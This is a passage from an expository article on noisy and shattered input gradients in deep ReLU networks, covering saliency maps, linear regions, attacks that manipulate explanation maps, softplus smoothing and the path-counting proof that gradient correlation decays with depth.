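# Shattered and noisy input gradients in deep networks

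## Input gradients, saliency maps and three kinds of noise

The input gradient of a neural network is the vector of partial derivatives of one output with respect to each input value. In an image classifier, the input values are pixel brightnesses and the output is usually the score of one class, so each entry of the gradient is the rate at which that score changes as one pixel gets brighter. Computing the gradient takes a single backward pass, which makes it the simplest way to find out which parts of an input matter. Many more elaborate explanation methods build on it. In deep networks, though, the gradient can change sharply when the input barely changes, and when displayed as an image it often looks like television static. Researchers call this noise, but they use the word for at least three different things, and a result about one does not automatically apply to the others.

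### Layers, ReLUs and the gradient

A layered network transforms its input in steps. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable numbers (the weights), adds a constant to each result (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function. For this function, image networks have very often used ReLU, max(0, a), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one row of the matrix with its bias and ReLU. It is active for an input if its output is positive, and co-active for two inputs if it is active for both.

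The last layer of a classifier has no ReLU and produces one score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Work on input gradients mostly uses logits, and Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) derive the reason in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. The gradient of a class probability p equals p times the difference between the gradient of that class's logit and the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. If p is close to 0, the product is also close to 0. If p is close to 1, the weighted average consists almost entirely of the class's own gradient, so the difference is close to 0. A very confident classifier therefore has a probability gradient near zero at every pixel, whatever the image.

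The easiest gradient to work out belongs to a linear model. Take an "image" of three pixels and the score

S = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 1.

Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises S by 0.2, and raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers S by 0.3. The gradient is (2, −3, 0.5), which is the weight vector. It does not depend on the pixel values, so a black image, a white image and a photograph all have the same gradient.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from the linear case, where the size of a weight measures the importance of its pixel. It extends this idea to deep networks by approximating the class score near a given image with a linear model whose weights are the gradient at that image. These weights depend on the image, unlike those of a linear classifier.

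For example, suppose a network has one hidden layer with neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1), and its output is S = 2h₁ + 3h₂. For the image (1, 0, 0.5), the values inside the two ReLUs are 1 and −0.5, so only h₁ is active. A small change to any pixel leaves h₂ at zero, so the gradient is 2 × (1, −1, 0) = (2, −2, 0). For the image (1, 0.6, 0.5), both neurons are active, and h₂ adds 3 × (0, 1, 1) to the gradient, which becomes (2, 1, 3). Only h₁ is co-active for the two images.

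With more layers the same calculation becomes a product of matrices:

gradient = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ ⋯ D₍L₋₁₎ w_L.

Each W is a layer's weight matrix, w_L holds the last layer's weights for the chosen class, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. Backpropagation evaluates this product from right to left, from the output back to the pixels, and inactive neurons block the gradient. Multiplying out the matrices gives each pixel's derivative as a sum over the paths from that pixel to the output on which every neuron is active, where each path contributes the product of its weights. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) uses this form in its proofs. In the example, pixel 2 of the second image has two active paths, which contribute −2 and 3, so its derivative is 1.

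The weight matrices are the same for every input, so the gradient depends on the input only through the D matrices, that is, through which neurons are active. As long as that pattern stays fixed, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant, and its gradient does not change. A set of inputs over which this holds is called a linear region.

Many modern networks contain two further components. Batch normalization computes

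y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + δ,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of a neuron's value x over a batch of inputs, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and δ are a learned scale and shift. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to speed up training. Once training ends they replace the batch statistics with fixed ones, so the layer becomes a constant scaling and shift, and a ReLU network that contains it still consists of linear regions.

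A skip connection computes

y = F(x) + x,

where F stands for a few ordinary layers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, used it to train networks of up to 152 layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the backward product the addition contributes the matrix of F plus the identity matrix, so part of the gradient bypasses F altogether. Networks of this kind are residual networks, or resnets. The literature on shattering reserves "feedforward" for networks without skip connections, which is narrower than the usual meaning of the word.

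### Saliency maps

A saliency map is an image classifier's input gradient displayed as an image. Simonyan and colleagues trained a convolutional network, whose layers slide small filters across the picture, on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test photograph, they computed the gradient of the top class's logit, took absolute values and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. They averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph, which probably made the final maps less irregular.

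The maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to seed a segmentation algorithm and entered the method in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, where its error was 46.4%. The winning method had an error of 29.9%, but unlike the saliency method, it was trained on object locations.

Still, early users found the maps hard to read. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) calls raw gradient maps "typically visually noisy" and shows one for a photograph of a gazelle, in which the bright pixels are scattered and only roughly match the animal. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier studies with the same complaint. The noisy appearance depends partly on how the map is drawn. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and the map can come out almost entirely black unless these outliers are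 capped, as Smilkov and colleagues do at the 99th percentile. They wrote that nobody could tell in advance whether the noise reflected how networks really classify, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes the question as open.

### Two ways to measure irregularity

Measuring noise requires a reference for what "no structure" looks like. White noise is a sequence of independent random values, such as coin flips scored +1 and −1:

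+1, −1, −1, +1, +1, +1, −1, +1.

Brown noise is the running sum of such a sequence, here

1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2.

White noise and brown noise are both random, but neighbouring values of brown noise differ by only one step, so they lie close together. This difference shows up in the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between a sequence and a copy of itself shifted by some number of places. For a long stretch of white noise, the autocorrelation is near zero at every nonzero shift. For brown noise, it stays high at short shifts and falls off gradually. Balduzzi and colleagues compare gradients along a line of inputs with both kinds of noise.

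The usual tool for measuring graininess in an image is the spatial power spectrum. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light and dark to patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel, and the spectrum gives the strength of each. Smooth shapes have most of their power at low frequencies, fine detail and static have most of theirs at high frequencies, and white noise has equal power at all of them. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) average the spectra of maps over 1,000 images and fit a straight line to the result. The more steeply the line falls, the less fine-grained content the maps contain. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) instead multiply the power at each frequency by the frequency itself and add up the results. They call this sum the expected frequency,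 and it is higher for grainier maps.

### Shattering, spatial noise and run-to-run variation

Shattering concerns gradients at different inputs. Imagine moving through five almost identical images and recording the derivative for a single pixel. In a shallow network the readings might be 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9. In a shattered one they might be 0.7, −1.2, 0.1, 0.9, −0.4, and knowing one reading is no help in guessing the next. The formal measure is gradient correlation. Draw the network's weights at random many times, write g₁ and g₂ for the gradients at two inputs, and compute

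E[g₁g₂] / √(E[g₁²] E[g₂²]),

where E is the average over the draws. Shattering is the decline of this quantity as networks get deeper, until the gradient as a function of the input resembles white noise. Balduzzi and colleagues refer to the loss of "spatial structure" in gradients, but they mean structure across inputs, and the phrase invites confusion with the noise that one sees in a saliency map.

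This visible noise is spatial noise, meaning irregular variation between neighbouring pixels within one map, for one input and one network. For example, a row of six pixels with gradient (0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2) gives a smooth map, and a row with gradient (0.9, −0.1, 0.0, −1.2, 0.3, 0.7) gives a noisy one.

Run-to-run variation is the difference between the gradients for one image when the same architecture is trained several times on the same data from different random starts. Suppose four such networks give one pixel the derivatives 1, −1, 2 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 1.1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is less than one half. Woerl and colleagues compute this ratio over whole images by dividing the length of the mean gradient vector by the length of the vector of standard deviations. They trained 30 copies of an 18-layer ResNet on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.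 The copies all had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, yet the average ratio was only about 0.59. For one photograph of a golf ball, the area that a single network's map highlighted had almost no overlap with the average map, though Woerl and colleagues picked that example by hand to show the variation.

Each kind of noise can occur without the others. The clearest example is a linear classifier with irregular weights, which has spatial noise but no shattering. Its saliency map is its weight vector, so the map looks like static. But its gradient is the same at every input, so the correlation between the gradients at any two inputs is exactly 1.

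Conversely, a network's gradients can be shattered even when its saliency maps are smooth. Balduzzi and colleagues study deep random ReLU networks whose input is a single number. If an added first step averages all the pixels of an image into that number, every pixel has the same influence on the output, so each saliency map is a uniform grey. The gradient's size and sign still jump between nearly identical images, because the gradients of the network after the averaging step are still shattered.

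Run-to-run variation is distinct from the other two kinds of noise. Woerl and colleagues found it weakest, by a large margin, in linear classifiers with a single layer of weights. Training such a classifier is a convex problem, so there are no separate valleys in which different starts could end up. If the best weights happen to be irregular, every run arrives at roughly the same noisy map. When they stacked several linear layers without ReLUs, the variation grew. Each of those networks is still a linear function of the image and cannot shatter, but separately trained copies learn different functions.

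Different kinds of noise have different remedies. SmoothGrad, by Smilkov and colleagues, averages the maps of many slightly perturbed copies of an image, which evens out differences between nearby inputs. Woerl and colleagues tested smoothed maps on three architectures and two datasets, and in every case the variation between training runs remained larger than the signal. Averaging maps over separately trained networks removes this variation but requires training dozens of networks.

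The three kinds of noise can still be related in practice. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that spatial noise is directly linked to sharp changes in the network's function. They distinguish the spatial spectrum of the gradient map from the spectrum of the network itself, which describes how abruptly the score changes as the pixel values change. According to their theorem, which the main text gives only informally, the high-frequency parts of the two spectra are proportional when the network is trained and neighbouring pixels in the data resemble each other, as they do in photographs. The proof starts from an input near at least one sharp change in the score. A linear classifier has no such input, so the theorem doesn't cover its static-like map.

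## How a tiny change of the input can change the gradient sharply

The score of a ReLU network is a continuous function of the pixels, but its gradient is not. The input space is divided into regions where the score is linear, so the gradient is constant within each region. At the border between two regions, a neuron switches on or off and the gradient jumps. Borders can lie very close together, so two images that look identical can have quite different gradients.

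One pixel x and two neurons are enough to see this. Take

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(x − 0.01).

Between 0 and 0.01 only the first neuron is active, and the slope is 3. Above 0.01 both are active, and the slope is 3 − 5 = −2. When x increases from 0.005 to 0.015, the output rises from 0.015 to 0.020, but the gradient flips from 3 to −2. If x is a pixel's brightness between 0 and 1, nobody would notice this change, which is about two and a half of the 255 steps in which an ordinary digital image stores brightness. Yet brightening the pixel slightly raises the score in the first image and lowers it in the second.

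The output cannot jump like this, because it can change by at most the steepest slope times the distance travelled, here 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. The gradient has no such limit. If the second neuron switched on at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the same flip would happen over a hundredth of the distance. The gradient also predicts the output poorly beyond the point where a neuron switches on. With the second neuron switching on at 0.01, the gradient at x = 0.005 predicts that a step of 0.01 will raise the output by 0.03, but the actual rise is 0.005.

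The size of the jump has a simple formula. Near a border where a single neuron switches, the score is

f(x) = r(x) + c·ReLU(a(x)),

where a is the value inside that neuron's ReLU, c is the derivative of the score with respect to the neuron's output, and r is everything else. Close to the border both r and a are linear functions plus a constant. On one side the gradient is ∇r and on the other it is ∇r + c∇a, so the jump is c∇a. In the three-pixel network of the previous section, moving from (1, 0, 0.5) to (1, 0.6, 0.5) switches on h₂, for which c = 3 and ∇a = (0, 1, 1). The jump is (0, 3, 3), which is the difference between the two gradients (2, −2, 0) and (2, 1, 3).

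A max-pooling layer shrinks a grid of values by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), it also creates a border wherever two values in a window tie for the largest.

### One hidden layer gives a random walk

In a network with many neurons the jumps add up, and Balduzzi and colleagues work out how in the simplest random case. The input is one number x. Each of N hidden neurons computes ReLU(x − bᵢ), and the output is the sum of these values weighted by wᵢ. The biases bᵢ and the weights wᵢ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/N.

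Neuron i is active when x is greater than bᵢ, and it then contributes slope wᵢ. The derivative at x is therefore the sum of the output weights of all the active neurons:

f′(x) = Σ wᵢ over all i with bᵢ < x.

Suppose there are four neurons with biases −0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 and weights 0.5, −0.8, 0.6 and −0.2. As x increases from −1 to 1, the derivative starts at 0 and becomes 0.5, −0.3, 0.3 and finally 0.1. Each border adds one neuron's random weight to the derivative, so the derivative follows a random walk along the input, which is the brown noise described in the previous section.

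Balduzzi and colleagues derive the limit for wide networks by numbering the neurons in order of their biases and replacing x with t, the fraction of neurons that are active. The derivative is then the sum of the first Nt weights. Each weight has variance 1/N, so the sum has variance t for any N. By Donsker's theorem, a standard result on random walks, the derivative as a function of t converges to Brownian motion as N grows. Brownian motion is a continuous random path whose changes over separate intervals are independent, each with a variance equal to the length of its interval.

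If k neurons are active at one input and m at another, with k smaller than m, the derivatives at the two inputs share k terms, and their correlation over random weights is √(k/m). With 200 neurons, inputs that activate 100 and 110 of them have derivatives with a correlation of about 0.95. Crossing a single border, where one neuron switches on or off, changes the derivative by about 0.07, compared with a typical size of 0.7 when half the neurons are active.

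The walk is regular in t but not in x, because with the biases drawn as above, about 95% of the borders of a 200-neuron network lie within 0.14 of zero. Further out, the derivative hardly changes.

### How densely the borders lie

In a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, a line of inputs crosses at most N borders, but in a deeper network it can cross many more. Balduzzi and colleagues infer that gradient discontinuities proliferate as networks get deeper. They cite a 2014 result by Montúfar, Pascanu, Cho and Bengio, who showed that adding layers can increase the count of linear regions exponentially, whereas making the layers wider increases it only polynomially.

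A folding function makes the exponential growth concrete. Let

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

On the interval from 0 to 1, T rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. If a second layer applies T again, each half of the interval gets its own rise and fall, which makes four straight pieces. Ten such layers use 20 neurons and produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces, whose slopes alternate between +1,024 and −1,024. A network with a single hidden layer would need more than a thousand neurons to produce that many pieces.

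The construction works only because each layer's output crosses the next layer's border at ½. With 0.9 and 1.8 in place of the 2 and the 4, the first layer's output never exceeds 0.45, so no later layer reaches its border and the network has two pieces however many layers it has. Carefully chosen weights can produce exponentially many pieces, but ordinary weights might not.

In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved that in networks with random weights, the average number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the total number of neurons, far below the exponential maximum. They also proved that, in these networks, the average distance from an input to the nearest region border shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of neurons. In their experiments, the number of regions also stayed far below the maximum after training.

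Proportional growth still makes borders dense. An image classifier can apply ReLU millions of times to one photograph, so even a very short line between two photographs should cross many borders. Exponential growth isn't needed to explain why gradients change over short distances.

How much the gradient changes depends on the size of the jumps at the borders and on how much of the gradient is preserved across a series of jumps, not just on the number of borders. The one-hidden-layer network above can have any number of borders, but its derivatives at neighbouring inputs remain highly correlated because each added neuron also makes every jump smaller. In deep feedforward networks with random weights, very little of the gradient is preserved, because the correlation between gradients at different inputs falls exponentially with depth.

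### One pixel on the way between two photographs

Trained image classifiers show the same fluctuation, at least in the one published line measurement by Smilkov and colleagues. They added one sample of random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 per value, to a photograph and moved in a straight line from the original to the noisy copy. At points along the line, they recorded the derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of one pixel. All three derivatives changed strongly, even though a person cannot tell the two ends of the line apart and the network classified every image along it correctly.

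Smilkov and colleagues plotted each derivative as a fraction of the largest entry in the whole gradient at that point, to verify that the fluctuations were significant. This is sensible, but the largest entry can also change along the line, which may cause some of the movement in the curves. The measurement also covers only one pixel of one image in one random direction. They use it to motivate their conjecture that saliency maps look noisy because the derivatives fluctuate sharply at small scales. They grant that averaging might clean up the maps for some other reason, such as noise affecting different textures differently.

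### Changing the map while keeping the prediction

A stronger test is to search for the nearby image with the most different map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, did this for 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and a trained SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. They allowed each pixel value to change by at most a fixed amount, up to 8 brightness levels, and required the predicted class to stay the same. Within these limits they used three attacks:

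- The top-k attack lowers the share of the map that falls on the k pixels that were most important at the start.
- The mass-centre attack pushes the map's centre of mass as far as possible from where it was.
- The targeted attack concentrates the map on a region chosen in advance. In one example the map for a trailer truck moved to a cloud above it.

Each attack takes 300 small steps, each following the gradient of the map's change. In a ReLU network that gradient is zero almost everywhere, because the map is constant within each region. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore compute the steps on a copy of the network that replaces ReLU with a smooth function, then test the resulting image on the original network.

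Their baseline, which changes every pixel by +8 or −8 at random, is the most relevant part for noise. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for the plain gradient and for two more elaborate methods, integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a reference image) and DeepLIFT (which compares neurons' activity with that for a reference image). The top-k and mass-centre attacks did far more damage than the random changes, and neither changed the predicted class or had much effect on the confidence.

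Ghorbani and colleagues explain the power of the attacks by the number of pixels. For a score of the form S = g(w·x), where g is a curved function, a small change δ of the image changes each pixel's derivative by the relative amount

(w·δ) g″(w·x) / g′(w·x).

If every entry of δ has size ε and the same sign as the matching weight, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum grows with the number of pixels if the overall length of the weight vector is fixed. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, and a neuron whose weights all have the same size, matching the signs changes the neuron's input about 390 times as much as random signs typically do. Consistent with this, the small CIFAR-10 images, of 32 × 32 pixels, proved more robust than ImageNet photographs.

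The formula does not fully explain what Ghorbani and colleagues measured. In this model, the relative change is the same for every pixel, so the whole map gets brighter or darker but the ranking of pixels stays the same. They also normalize their maps, which would remove even the change in brightness. The ranking can change only if the gradient is a sum over several neurons with different weight vectors, and their shares of the sum grow or shrink by different amounts. Real networks are like this, and the argument about the number of pixels still applies to each neuron separately.

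The attacks of Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, are more ambitious, because they aim for a complete map chosen in advance. For each of six explanation methods they ran 100 attacks on VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each run took two random test images. One image supplied its map as the target hᵗ, and gradient descent altered the other image, x, to minimize

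‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where x′ is the altered image, h its map, g the network's output and γ a weight that balances the two terms. In one example, a photograph of a dog ends up with the map of a cat, and in another the map becomes an image of the sentence "this explanation was manipulated".

The predicted class stayed the same in all the runs, and the median change in the output vector was on the order of 0.001. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore rule out more change in the output than Ghorbani and colleagues do, since nearly all the class probabilities stayed almost constant, not just the predicted class. Attacks on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 gave comparable results when the logits, the values before the softmax, were also held nearly constant. This matters because a confident classifier's logits can change while its probabilities barely do.

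Both papers study worst cases. An attacker can find a neighbouring image with almost any map, but this does not mean that a typical neighbour has a very different one. The random-sign baseline comes closer to measuring typical neighbours. Ghorbani and colleagues also argue that the network is fragile, not the gradient method, because each map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at its own input.

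### Curvature and the softplus remedy

Dombrowski and colleagues explain geometrically why the gradient can change while the output stays constant. All the images with the same score as x form a surface in the space of images, and the gradient is perpendicular to this surface, just as the direction of steepest ascent on a hiking map is perpendicular to the contour line. Moving along the surface leaves the score unchanged, but the gradient changes direction wherever the surface bends.

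Curvature measures how fast it turns. On a circle of radius R, a walk of length d turns the perpendicular by d/R radians, and the curvature is 1/R. A surface in many dimensions has a separate curvature for each of its principal directions. Let n(p) be the gradient at p scaled to length 1, let λ be the largest of these curvatures in absolute value anywhere near p, and let d(p, q) be the length of the shortest route from p to q along the surface. Then the theorem is

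‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| d(p, q) ≤ βC d(p, q).

Here C depends on the network's weights, and β belongs to the activation function, which has to be softplus instead of ReLU:

softplus(a) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βa)).

Softplus is a ReLU with a rounded corner. Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1, mostly within an interval of width 4/β around zero, so a larger β gives a sharper corner. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU, and the bound on how fast the gradient can change grows without limit. This matches the linear-region view of ReLU networks, in which a surface of equal score consists of flat pieces and the gradient changes direction abruptly at the kinks where they meet.

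The bound also requires the gradient not to get too short near p, and it is only an upper limit. A smaller β lowers the limit and so guarantees more stability, but the limit does not measure how much the maps of a real network vary. The proof builds C from products of the sizes of the weight matrices, so for a deep network C is probably far too large for the bound to be numerically useful.

The remedy that follows from the theorem is to leave the trained classifier as it is and to replace ReLU by softplus only when computing the map. This differs from training a network with a smoothed ReLU, which changes the classifier. The two-neuron function from the start of this section shows what the replacement does:

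| Activation used for the gradient | Gradient at x = 0.005 | Gradient at x = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3 | −2 |
| Softplus, β = 1,000 | 2.95 | −1.97 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | −0.02 | −0.66 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | −0.990 | −0.995 |

With β = 1 the gradient is almost the same at both inputs, but it is the slope of a blurred version of f, not the slope of f at either input. Averaging the ordinary gradient over random shifts of x much wider than 0.01 gives nearly the same number. About half of the shifted inputs fall below zero, where the slope is 0, and nearly all the others fall above 0.01, where it is −2, so the average is about −1. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a single ReLU neuron, the softplus gradient equals the average gradient under a particular bell-shaped noise, so SmoothGrad's averaging is close to softplus smoothing in that case. They don't prove this for deeper networks,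 but they observe that the two methods produce similar-looking maps.

In experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues, lowering β on a manipulated image restored the original map, and a value around 1 worked well. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, but such attacks were considerably less successful. Softplus smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the image, typically 10 to 50 copies. However, softplus smoothing also changes the map. Dombrowski and colleagues note that at small β the gradient map starts to resemble the maps of other explanation methods, such as guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass.

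### When the map moves instead of flickering

SmoothGrad's averaging makes sense if each pixel of the map has a stable value to which small changes of the input add a random error, because averaging cancels these errors. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* that noise in the input instead moves parts of the map to other places.

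The argument for convolutional networks relies on two mechanisms. Max-pooling sends the gradient back only to the position that held the largest value in the window, so if noise raises a neighbour above it, the whole gradient goes to the neighbour instead. In a layer where the image has already been shrunk eightfold, a shift of one position amounts to about eight pixels in the gradient map. Noise also activates neurons that would be inactive for the clean input, which opens new paths for the gradient. If a ReLU's input is −1 without noise and the noise there has standard deviation 1, the neuron is active about 16% of the time, and its average output is about 0.08 instead of 0.

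Essafouri and colleagues used a trained network that predicts the weather over France one hour ahead on a grid with points about 2.5 km apart. For 100 rainy situations from 2023, they computed the gradient of the predicted rain around Paris with respect to the high-altitude west-east wind, with and without noise added to the wind field. When the noise was below 0.4 of the field's range, the forecast error grew by less than 1%, but the centre of mass of the gradient map moved by 10 to 15 km on average, or four to six grid points. The map's highest point moved by up to about 32 km, and by up to about 115 km when the network forecast five hours ahead using its own predictions as input.

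The experiment does not test the max-pooling argument, though, because this network has no max-pooling. It shrinks its grid with strided convolutions, which skip positions, and also contains attention layers. The noise is also large, whereas the earlier experiments used tiny changes. Its standard deviation is at least a tenth of the field's range, and the forecast may have been robust to it because only one of the 21 input fields received noise.

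It is also hard to tell whether importance moves across the map or each point fluctuates independently. Essafouri and colleagues computed an optimal transport plan, which turns the clean map into the noisy one by moving importance as short a distance as possible, and found that importance moved between adjacent points. But because the plan minimizes distance, it would also move importance from falling points to nearby rising ones if every point fluctuated independently. Similarly, the highest point can jump a long way when two distant peaks of similar height fluctuate in place. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with a map given independent errors.

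If noise shifts the maps, averaging blurs them. Suppose a clean map has one bright pixel in a row of five, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and that across three noisy copies the pixel moves one place left in one, one place right in another, and stays put in the third. The average is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0), which matches none of the three maps. Essafouri and colleagues instead average the positions, using the Wasserstein barycentre, which would put the bright pixel back in the middle. Their maps were far more stable under noise than SmoothGrad's. They also tested faithfulness, meaning whether hiding the most important points changes the forecast more than hiding random ones. For five-hour forecasts, the difference between the methods was negligible (0.762 against 0.757, with standard errors of about 0.016).

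Displacement would also change how to read the other measurements in this section. The bright pixels in (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) are neighbours, but a pixel-by-pixel comparison finds no overlap between the two maps. A map made of fine speckle could therefore lose most of its top 1,000 pixels by shifting slightly, even if its content otherwise stayed the same. In the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues, random changes to the input replaced most of the top 1,000 pixels but did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps, and the disturbance was confined to local pockets. Small shifts would produce that pattern, as would individual pixels flickering independently.

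## Why gradients at different inputs lose their correlation as depth grows

With one hidden layer, the derivative of a random ReLU network follows a random walk along the input, so nearby inputs have similar derivatives. Balduzzi and colleagues found that this similarity disappears in deeper networks. They showed this on a model small enough to plot and explained it with a theorem. The theorem relies on an assumption about pairs of inputs, which fails in the simplest ReLU networks. Gradients in those networks still lose their correlation, but much more slowly.

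### A network with one input and one output

Balduzzi and colleagues used a model that takes one number and returns one number, with 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer and random, untrained weights. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart. The gradients used in training are more complicated because they depend on the loss, are averaged over a batch of examples and have a huge number of entries. The small model avoids these complications and isolates the effect of the layers. It is still relevant to training because the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Every weight update uses the derivative with respect to a hidden neuron, which is an input gradient of the layers above it.

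If all the neurons were linear, a plot of the derivative against the input would be a horizontal line. With one hidden layer, the derivative's autocorrelation, averaged over 20 runs, resembles that of brown noise. As layers are added, the autocorrelation quickly approaches that of white noise, and with 24 layers the plot itself looks like white noise.

The 24-layer network also uses mean-centring, which subtracts from each neuron its average over the inputs. Without centring or biases, the derivative of this ReLU network could not become white noise at any depth. Doubling a positive input would double every neuron's value and therefore the output, so the derivative would be the same at all positive inputs. It would take one other value at all negative inputs, so its plot would be a single step.

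### Counting active paths

The theorem of Balduzzi and colleagues applies to fully connected networks with N neurons in every layer and independent weights with mean 0 and variance 2/N. Kaiming He and colleagues proposed this variance in 2015 because it keeps the variance of the signal constant from layer to layer. The theorem also assumes that the two inputs are "typical", meaning that in every layer each input activates half of the neurons and a quarter of the neurons are active for both. Under these assumptions, the correlation between the gradients at the two inputs is 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers between the input and the output.

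The proof starts from the sum over paths. For one input value and the input x,

g(x) = Σ W_α A_α(x),

where α runs over all paths to the output, W_α is the product of the weights along the path, and A_α(x) is 1 if every neuron on the path is active for x and 0 otherwise.

The products of the weights along two different paths are uncorrelated, even if the paths overlap. Suppose one path has weights a and b, and another has weights a and c. The average of ab·ac is E[a²]·E[b]·E[c], which is zero because b and c have mean zero. When a path's product is multiplied by itself, every weight is squared, so the average is (2/N)^L.

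When we multiply g(x₁) by g(x₂) and average over the weights, all the products of different paths drop out. What remains is

E[g(x₁) g(x₂)] = (number of co-active paths) × (2/N)^L,

where a co-active path is one that is active for both inputs. The variance at a single input follows the same formula with the number of active paths.

Under this assumption, each input has N/2 active neurons per layer and therefore (N/2)^L active paths, so the variance is (N/2)^L × (2/N)^L = 1. The two inputs share N/4 active neurons per layer and therefore (N/4)^L co-active paths, so the covariance is (N/4)^L × (2/N)^L = 1/2^L. Each added layer leaves the variance unchanged and halves the covariance.

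For N = 200 and L = 3, there are 8 million paths, of which 1 million are active for a given input and 125,000 are active for both inputs. Each path weight has variance one millionth, so each gradient has variance 1 and the correlation between the two gradients is 0.125. The best linear prediction of one gradient from the other removes less than 2% of the variance. For L = 10, each input has 10²⁰ active paths, but fewer than one in a thousand of them is also active for the other input, and the correlation is 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

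Balduzzi and colleagues limit the theorem to networks at initialization and expect training to reduce shattering. They chose the set-up for convenience and claim that substantial changes to it would alter the exact numbers but not the exponential decay.

The proof averages over the weights while holding the pattern of active neurons fixed. This step needs more care because the weights determine the pattern. *Optimal Estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz Constants of Deep Random ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) describes this dependence as a major challenge in analysing such gradients. For example, a single neuron with weight w and input 1 is active only when w is positive, so the weight of an active path is positive on average, not zero.

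The shortcut is nevertheless sound in very wide networks if the output weights are independent of all the others and have mean zero. Under this condition, the weights in the backward pass behave like a fresh random copy of the forward weights, according to a result that *The Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) applies. *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) calls this gradient independence and reports that formulas derived from it closely matched simulations.

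The set-up in the proof violates the condition because its output is the unweighted sum of the last layer's ReLU values. That sum is never negative, so without biases its gradient cannot average to zero. Giving the last layer's values random output weights with mean 0 and variance 1 fixes this and leaves all the counts above unchanged.

### The angle between two inputs sets the layer factor

The assumption that a quarter of the neurons are co-active matters more. If a fraction c of a layer's N neurons are co-active and each input still activates half of them, the layer multiplies the covariance by N·c × 2/N = 2c. This factor is 1/2 when c is a quarter and 1 when the two inputs activate exactly the same neurons.

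In a layer without biases, the co-active fraction depends only on the angle θ between the two vectors that enter the layer. A neuron is active for a vector if its weights point within 90 degrees of it. Random normal weights point in every direction equally often. In the plane of the two vectors, the directions within 90 degrees of one vector form a half-circle, and the two half-circles overlap in an arc of π − θ radians out of 2π. The co-active fraction is therefore (π − θ)/2π, and the layer factor is

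2c = 1 − θ/π.

At 90 degrees this is 1/2, as in the theorem. At 60 degrees it is 2/3, and for opposite vectors it is 0. Two inputs are thus "typical" if their vectors are at a right angle to each other when they enter every layer.

A ReLU layer shrinks the angle between orthogonal inputs. Its outputs are never negative, so two output vectors have a positive dot product if they share an active neuron. For orthogonal inputs to a wide layer, the two values arriving at a neuron are independent normal variables, and the cosine of the angle between the output vectors is 1/π, or about 0.32, so the angle is about 71 degrees. *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that ReLU layers make orthogonal inputs positively correlated.

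For any angle, the rule in very wide layers is

cos θ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π,

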